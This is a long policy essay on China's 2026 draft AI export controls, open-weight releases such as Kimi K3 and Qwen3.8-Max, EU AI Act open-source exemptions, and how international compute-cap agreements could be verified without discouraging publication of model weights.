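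As written, the draft favours APIs because a company selling API access needs no licence. The size of that advantage depends on whether licences for open releases are automatic in practice. Few developers will give up a valuable release to avoid an afternoon of filing, but the advantage will grow if officials start to question or delay applications, even if the written rule stays the same.

The draft could even encourage some developers to publish their weights. A start-up short of chips might want a foreign cloud company to host its model. If it hands over the weights privately, it may need an ordinary export licence. If it publishes them as open source, it gets an automatic one, and the cloud company can download them like anyone else. But Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to sign a separate commercial agreement, and the spokesperson didn't explain whether weights released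 on such terms would count as open source.

### The registration duty

The duty to register began on 16 October and lasts until the ministries adopt the revised catalogue. It covers exports already under way. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases.

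Publishing weights isn't on that list by name, but a licence that lets anyone in the world use a model also covers people abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration for open-source release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to 玉渊谭天. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration was not its first permission to operate internationally. MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered several recent models and others it expected to release, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

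Two registrations within six days suggest the procedure was quick, at least for well-known companies in its first week. But they may not be typical, because they gave the authorities good publicity when people abroad were asking whether China was closing its AI industry.

Registration requires much less information than a compute inspection would. According to China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部), the form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. Companies decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. A developer that wrongly estimated its training compute at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore conclude that it fell below the 10^26 threshold, and published weights might later help someone challenge that estimate. The likely consequence is a dispute over the missing registration, since the draft allows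 developers to train above 10^26 FLOP.

Other developers also continued to publish weights. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1-Pro in November. The ministries had apparently not adopted a final catalogue by early December, so only the registration duty, the lighter part of the package, has had a chance to affect anyone.

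### The talks that came before

Beijing had considered going further by limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks on the idea from June 2026. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

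Reuters made the talks public on 7 July. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) connects them to controls that the US Commerce Department had put on Anthropic's latest models in early June because of their hacking abilities, and had since lifted. The Financial Times also reported on the talks on 21 July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that officials had discussed limiting foreign users' downloads of weights while letting foreign customers keep access to models and services. Such limits would have pushed developers directly from weights to APIs.

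The developers don't seem to have felt pressured. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The report adds that the consensus in favour of open weights is probably less durable than they believe. Moonshot published K3's weights six days after the Financial Times report. Alibaba, which had been in the talks, published Qwen3.8-Max in August.

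Those dates may also reflect a rush to publish before the rules changed. A company that expects a ban on foreign downloads has a reason to publish before it takes effect, especially since the October draft would leave public technology outside the controls. Neither company is known to have acted for this reason, and both had commercial motives. Still, a burst of releases before a rule takes effect could be mistaken for confidence when companies are partly hurrying to avoid the rule. Anyone measuring a treaty's effect would have to allow for the same possibility.

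The October draft was much closer to the least restrictive options. According to 玉渊谭天, officials began drafting in the first half of the year and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said that officials adjusted some of the AI entries over several months to keep up with the industry, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' requests. The developers' interest in publishing may therefore have influenced the rule while it was being drafted.

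None of the stated reasons for the controls involves hiding how a model was trained. The ministry's spokesperson cited AI systems that write malicious code, which attackers could use against infrastructure or government networks. 荣 emphasises the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Beijing prohibited the sale in April 2026. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said the catalogue would help stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

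玉渊谭天, an account close to the state, presents outside examination of weights as an advantage even while defending the new controls. It argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one for safety takes far fewer, so open weights let researchers and governments in many countries check for risks themselves. Officials may not all agree, and safety testing is less threatening than an investigation of training compute.

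The draft would still let Beijing legally block a release that would expose a treaty breach, because officials could withhold the licence, and even the company might not learn the real reason.

### Do Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 meet the tests?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and the model behind Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, so both exceed the 2-trillion threshold. Anyone can confirm this by counting the published weights. To get under the threshold, Alibaba would have had to cut its model by about 17% and Moonshot by about 29%.

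Neither model clearly meets the compute threshold. Qwen3.8-Max would reach about a fifth of it if Alibaba trained the model on as many tokens as Qwen3-Max.

The hardware estimate from Unemployment Labs allows a rough calculation of K3's training compute. If each Blackwell chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second and achieves 35% of that speed, 2,000 chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in two months, and 3,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 in three months. Training with 8-bit numbers could double the higher figure to 4 × 10^25. The total crosses the Chinese threshold only at the top of the study's range, where 8,000 chips training in 8-bit for three months would perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

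| Model | Parameters (test: 2 trillion) | Training compute (test: 10^26 FLOP) | Top-ten ranking | Weights public before 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion: meets it | Probably below | Yes, in July 2026 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion: meets it | Probably below | Not needed for the result | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion: below | Not needed for the result | Yes, according to 荣 | Yes |
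| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion: meets it | Not needed for the result | Not needed for the result | No |

AKE's risk briefing *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked K3 third among model families on several composite benchmarks.

All four models meet at least one test, and none of those results depends on an estimate of training compute. Weight forensics would add almost nothing to enforcement, because an official could classify K3 from its configuration file and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from a public leaderboard. An official could check a published model against a treaty's parameter cap just as easily.

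The practical effect on these models is small. 荣 concludes that the open versions of K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are not meaningfully restricted because their weights are already public. ERNIE 5.0 does not qualify for this exemption because Baidu has kept its weights private, but Baidu can still sell access to it abroad. K3.1-Pro came out after the registration duty began. If it meets one of the tests, the exemption for older public technology would not cover its new weights, and Moonshot would have had to register.

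The top-ten ranking test is the hardest to plan around. A model's size stays fixed, but its rank falls when competitors release something better, so a model could need a licence in March and not in June. Its rank also depends on which benchmarks officials choose, and 荣 and 玉渊谭天 both report the test without naming a leaderboard.

### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act treats publishing a model as already providing some of the transparency regulators want. The Act normally requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models, but it exempts providers of free and open-source models from both duties. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of these open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their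 training data.

To qualify, the provider has to publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and how to use it, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't meet this condition if, for example, it limits the model to research or requires a separate agreement once a user passes a certain size. Qwen3.8-27B has a standard permissive licence, so it should meet the licence condition. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max probably don't, because large hosts have to negotiate commercial terms with the developers.

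A model classed as posing systemic risk loses the exemption, and the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. On the estimates above, Qwen3.8-Max probably exceeds that threshold, and K3 may or may not.

Open-source developers have a stronger reason than closed ones to stay just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because crossing it also means losing their exemption. At 9 × 10^24 FLOP, an open-source developer avoids the documentation duties that a closed competitor has to meet. At 1.1 × 10^25, both have to meet them, along with the extra duties for systemic risk.

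Above the compute threshold, the Act imposes the same duties whether a developer releases weights or offers an API, but some, such as tracking serious incidents and reducing risks, are easier to carry out on a service the developer controls. This favours APIs even though the Act doesn't require them, and the advantage is unrelated to what the weights might reveal about training.

California's SB 53 has no comparable exemption, and a company can't avoid the law's requirements by offering a model through an API instead of releasing its weights.

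### Why Meta kept some Llama models out of the EU

In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which could interpret images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. This is the best-known case of a developer withholding weights because of European rules. The immediate dispute was over privacy law. A month earlier, Ireland's data protection regulator had asked Meta to delay training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe, and Meta had paused the plan.

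In September 2024 Meta published Llama 3.2, which included vision models with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. The licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the vision models, although Europeans could use products that other companies had built with them. The text-only models had no such restriction. Meta put a similar clause in the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025. That month it also announced that it would start training on Europeans' public posts, so the licence restriction remained even as the privacy dispute eased.

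Compute thresholds can't explain which models Meta held back. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe and reported about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, nearly four times the EU's threshold. The 11-billion-parameter vision model, which Europeans couldn't license, was built on an 8-billion-parameter text model that took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Even with the image training added, it used far less compute than Llama 3.1 405B. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but Meta already knew where the threshold would be.

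Meta also kept publishing weights rather than switching to an API. It released the vision models to the rest of the world and used the licence to exclude Europeans. This restricted who could use the models, but anyone elsewhere could still examine the weights, so the decision gave Meta no protection from weight forensics. The episode shows that a large developer will withhold weights from a valuable market over legal uncertainty, even before anyone has fined it.

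### What deterrence would look like in the data

Tax economists have a standard method for detecting whether people change their behaviour to avoid a threshold. If a tax starts at a certain income, they fit a smooth curve to the number of people at incomes well away from that point, then compare the curve with the number who report earning just below it. An unusually high number below the threshold, with a gap above it, is called bunching.

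The same method could work for models. Suppose analysts expect, from past trends, ten new open-weight models next year with between 1.5 trillion and 2 trillion parameters, and another ten with between 2 trillion and 2.5 trillion. If they find sixteen in the lower group and four in the upper one, developers have probably shrunk about six models to stay under China's line. If they find ten in the lower group and four in the upper one, six large models are missing. Their developers may have moved them to APIs, kept them internal or never trained them, and only a move to an API leaves a public trace. Counts this small also vary by chance, so finding seven or thirteen models where ten were expected would be unremarkable.

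This method works much better with parameter counts than with training compute, because outside estimates of compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP might appear in a database anywhere between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26. If models were clustered just below 10^26, errors of that size would hide the cluster by spreading it across both sides of the threshold. Developers' own figures are more precise, but developers worried about the threshold have the most reason not to publish theirs.

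Under the Chinese draft, meeting any one of the tests is enough to require a licence, so a company gains nothing by cutting a model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion if the smaller version still ranks in the world's top ten. It would have to publish a noticeably weaker model, accept the licence or sell access through an API. Bunching just below 2 trillion is therefore more likely among developers whose models are large but not among the best, and finding none among Moonshot's or Alibaba's flagships would prove very little.

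No such effect is visible yet. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out before the draft, so their developers didn't know officials would propose a threshold of 2 trillion. The draft was only seven weeks old in early December, and a developer that decided in October to train a smaller flagship would need months to finish it.

Developers haven't visibly moved large models to APIs in response to the Chinese draft either. In the best-documented shift of 2026, Alibaba instead published the weights of a Max model for the first time, and open releases continued after 16 October. In Europe, the clearest example of a withheld release is still the Llama licences, which restricted users by location.

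The Foundation Model Transparency Index found a decline in disclosure, but the decline came before the Chinese draft and affected closed developers as well as open ones. Competition is enough to explain it. More recent cases are mixed. Moonshot didn't name the chips behind K3, while Huawei and Upstage volunteered their token counts.

### Separating the cost of a rule from the fear of exposure

If Chinese developers publish far fewer weights in 2027, either the new forensic methods or a slow licensing office could be the cause. In the invented example used earlier, publishing full weights was worth 15 units more to a developer than publishing a distilled model. If the delay and lawyers' fees of applying for permission reduce the value of publishing full weights by 16 units, the developer chooses the distilled model even though it has nothing to hide. It makes the same choice if applying reduces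 that value by only 1 unit but the added risk of exposure reduces it by another 15.

The distinction between licensing burdens and fear of forensic scrutiny matters because the remedies differ. A government that wants more open releases can remove a licensing burden by issuing permits faster. Faster permits would not help a developer that fears what investigators will find in its weights, and might only show that licensing had never been the obstacle.

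In China, the effects of the draft rules and of forensic scrutiny are hard to separate because the two arrived within a month of each other. The ministries published their draft on 16 October, and Unemployment Labs showed on 12 November that restricted chips could be identified from published weights. Any developer that chose its flagship model's release plan after mid-November was exposed to both.

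Comparing companies offers a better test. The draft rules apply to all Chinese developers, but some have more reason to fear the chip study, which found signs of Blackwell chips in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot but not in those from Alibaba and Tencent. If all four companies publish fewer large models, the rules or some other shared pressure would be the more likely cause. Fear of exposure becomes more plausible if DeepSeek and Moonshot stop publishing them while Alibaba and Tencent continue.

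Even that comparison would rest on four companies with different businesses. Alibaba and Tencent run large clouds, which already gives them more reason to keep models private, and DeepSeek now has a safety policy that can block a release. A change in what companies disclose might be better evidence. A developer worried about investigators would want to remove token counts and chip hours from the technical report of a model it still publishes, while a licensing delay would give it no reason to do so.

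## Could an AI agreement be verified without penalising publication?

Withholding a model's weights keeps it secret from inspectors only if they have no other way to examine the model or its training run. The choice of what inspectors check can therefore influence whether developers publish their weights, even if the agreement doesn't mention publication.

If developers stopped publishing, inspectors would lose some leads, because a company that broke a compute cap might otherwise have released its illegal model to gain the customers and hosting capacity that an open release brings. Outsiders would lose more than inspectors, because a university lab can't demand training logs. Unemployment Labs found signs of Blackwell chips in Kimi K3 without help from any government, and couldn't have done so if Moonshot had kept the model behind an API. Lawful releases also help outsiders calibrate their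 tests of closed models.

An agreement couldn't rely on those leads, however. If ten developers secretly break a cap and only two publish the results, even a forensic test that never makes a mistake would find only two of the ten violations.

### What the main proposals rely on

The main verification proposals avoid this weakness by starting with chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, which inspectors can monitor. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must show the agreement's technical body all its training code and data. The body can also ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. These duties apply to the training run, so a developer can't avoid them by keeping the model private.

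In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report from 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing verification hardware in data centres. They also propose building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could process sensitive records without revealing them. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could within a few years of serious work. They assume that developers will learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

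*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of checks. Each should be able to verify compliance on its own once states have fully built it.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Most detailed view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
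| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared use | Can work with existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work, and a trusted cluster checks the declared work | Can work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs trusted clusters |
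| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | May not need the other side's cooperation | More adversarial; hard for third parties to check |

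The paper's six methods do not include examining public weights. The paper lists open-source information and satellite images among less robust supplements. The methods are designed to keep models, data and code confidential, so they don't require a model to be public.

The verification layers that rely on people are closest to ready. States could probably get around the technical layers until research advances much further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras before anyone perfects a tamper-proof sensor.

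If this kind of monitoring works, withholding weights hides very little. A model available only through an API still runs on chips, and inspectors who know what those chips are running can ask which declared training run produced the model.

The remaining secrecy depends on how many chips inspectors miss. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that about 99% of AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000. At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s would pass the draft's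 10^24 FLOP cap in about 12 days.

A violation that small might also escape the six layers, because the paper proposing them focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the same speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10^25 operations in two months, ten times the cap.

Post-training leaves another gap. The draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities, enough to exceed its 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training in about ten weeks. If the violator published the resulting model, an examiner could compare it with the original open model and show that it had been modified. It would be much harder to measure how much compute the modification used, so inspectors would still need other evidence.

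Rules on how people use models would discourage publication more directly than a training cap does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses ways to monitor every copy of a deployed model, and describes keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre as a promising approach. Nobody can monitor a model this way after its weights are public. A developer under such a rule would have to withhold its weights even if it had obeyed every limit on training, and better standards for forensic evidence wouldn't change that.

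### The arms-control trade-off

Inspectors who can confirm that a country is complying may also learn enough to threaten it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, monitoring can deter the first state from cheating if

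[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is the gain from succeeding compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success, monitors must catch it at least 33% of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they must catch it about 88% of the time. An agreement therefore needs more monitoring if anything makes secret training quicker.

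Monitoring also has an upper limit, because beyond some level of access the monitoring state learns so much about the other's weaknesses that it would rather exploit them than keep the deal. If the most intrusive acceptable monitoring catches 60% of secret programmes, an agreement is possible in the first case but not the second.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government. Between the world wars, the great powers limited capital ships, which spies could track, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors.

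If an honest developer withholds its weights to protect trade secrets, its rivals could take the secrecy as a sign of guilt, as happened with Iraq.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the theory to monitoring AI computing. A large training cluster is a visible industrial site that uses a lot of power, which makes it easier to monitor than a biological laboratory. But the same chips may also serve customers, analyse intelligence or do military work. An inspector who only wants to confirm a compute total could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and how a leading lab organises its research. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian uses.

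Daley expects better analysis to make the problem worse in some cases. A country must consider what a rival might infer from stored inspection data years later, so it shares less. The rival is then less certain and pushes harder for access. Weight forensics could start the same cycle. Each new method of reading weights gives developers another reason to withhold them, and inspectors then have to ask for more access to data centres.

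The comparison with arms control has limits. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitors sometimes miss a violation but never report one that didn't happen, whereas weight forensics can produce false alarms. Published weights are also less dependable evidence than a spy's count of warships, because a company can use a secret model every day for its own research, while a navy can't easily use a battleship and keep it hidden.

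Inspecting an AI model also differs from inspecting a battleship because an inspector who obtains a copy of a private model's weights has the model itself. A developer that has already published its weights doesn't face this risk, so it has less to lose from inspection, although it may still want to protect its data and code.

Technology might eventually make the trade-off less severe for AI than for older weapons. Cryptography could let an inspector confirm that a training run stayed under a cap without seeing how the developer trained the model. Daley calls this separation "filterability" and considers it unproven against a hostile state. He also doubts that AI rivals will always want a deal. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting rough parity, but a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring.

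### Designs that don't single out open weights

An agreement could impose the same inspection duties on every model above a threshold, published or not. In the decision model used earlier, a violator had a 50% chance of discovery if it published its full weights, and it switched to a distilled model at a penalty of 100. If inspecting unpublished models raised the chance of discovery to 48% for every choice except full publication, the violator would have no reason to hide its weights unless the penalty exceeded 750. At penalties well below that, it would already do better to obey the cap.

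The main objection is that published models would still face more scrutiny than unpublished ones, even though the same duties would apply to both. Rivals, journalists and researchers could examine only the published models, and could re-examine them as new tools appeared. The design also fails for models that inspectors don't know about, so it needs good chip monitoring.

Inspectors would need confidential access to unpublished weights, and developers would worry about theft. A secure area inside a chip could address this by running only code both sides have approved and giving neither side the other's data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues would rely on supervised access and forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices from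 a training site. They acknowledge that verification could still leak sensitive information.

Confidential inspection could also protect open developers. When inspectors approve a finished model, they could record a hash of its weights. If the developer later published the model, anyone could check that the public files matched the record, and the developer could cite the record in response to accusations. A match would prove only that inspectors had seen the same model, so the record's value would depend on the quality of the inspection.

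An agreement could also protect developers that declare how they trained a model before publishing it. Inspectors might promise not to penalise these developers on forensic evidence alone, and to let them correct honest mistakes. China's draft export rules offer automatic licences for open releases, so declaring training methods first need not cause a long delay.

A violator could file a false declaration to gain protection. Inspectors would have to check a sample of declarations, for example by re-running parts of the training, and withdraw protection from anyone who had lied. The draft agreement requires developers to report a training run before they start it, and forgiving illegal runs declared afterwards would weaken the cap.

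A high standard of proof would protect developers whose models only look suspicious. Forensic evidence could justify an inspection, but a penalty would require further evidence. This limit suits the forensic methods, because nobody knows how often they misjudge training compute. Some violators would escape, and governments would argue over how much evidence is enough.

Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of the ban could point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but nobody was sure how practical it was. A government defending one of its AI companies could similarly dismiss every forensic finding as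 uncertain, while one that wanted to leave the agreement could treat any anomaly as proof of cheating.

Daley suggests testing verification methods before such disputes begin, with agreed scenarios, disclosed funding and independent replication. For weight forensics, a neutral laboratory could train models with known amounts of compute and ask several teams to estimate those amounts from the weights. Negotiators would then have an error rate to debate, though only for models of a size the laboratory could afford to train.

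If openness were compulsory, developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by publishing less detailed technical reports. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by making AI labs more transparent. Plan A would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models.

Even Plan A would keep frontier weights private. Kokotajlo told Axios that labs should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". The plan's reasoning is that a secret project could build on published weights and users could remove the models' safeguards. Outsiders would instead study training code and records, which are much better evidence of training compute than finished weights. Leading companies would probably resist this disclosure, since they would lose much of their advantage over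 competitors. Published algorithms could also help a secret project get more out of a small number of hidden chips.

Scher and colleagues take that last risk more seriously. Their draft restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for advanced AI, and forbids publishing anything the technical body classifies as banned. If a developer found a much more efficient training method, Plan A might therefore require the developer to publish it, while the draft agreement might make publishing it illegal.

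### Would fewer open frontier models be a loss?

Some safety advocates would welcome fewer open releases. In comments to the US Commerce Department, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) argued that a developer should publish weights only if it can be confident that they won't cause significant harm. Once weights are public, users can cheaply remove a model's safety training and run it without monitoring. Later techniques may also give the model abilities that nobody had seen in it before release.

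Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. They think each release should depend on evidence that its risks are manageable, but they don't oppose openness in general.

Publishing a dangerous, illegally trained model exposes the violation but also spreads the model. Daley makes the related point that detecting an illegal run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". If inspectors can find such a model by other means, they should prefer that its developer never publish it. Otherwise, the world may learn of the violation only when it is too late to contain the model.

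The case for openness is stronger for lawful models. MIRI acknowledged that open access lets many more outside researchers study how models work and how to reduce their risks. It saw this as a reason to make the models of early 2024 more open, but called for other ways to support such research once models became more powerful.

Open models may also spread economic benefits more widely. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on the programming site GitHub in 2024, 98% more than the year before, and a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Project counts are weak evidence of how much anyone gained, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that specific evidence on the economic effects of advanced open-weight models is limited.

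Under a strict compute cap, the two sides would have less to disagree about. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with current algorithms to become dangerous only above that level. If they are right, deterring a compliant developer from publishing would reduce outside scrutiny and do little for safety. That could change as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start.

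Fear of forensics would also be a poor way to select which models stay private, because it discourages developers whose weights might look suspicious, whatever their models can do. A model with dangerous biological skills and well-documented training would face little pressure to stay private, while a harmless model from an unusually efficient team might never be released. Governments that want to keep dangerous models private could instead tie publication to safety tests, as Özcan and colleagues propose and as DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 does in part. Developers whose models passed would then have no new reason to withhold their weights.
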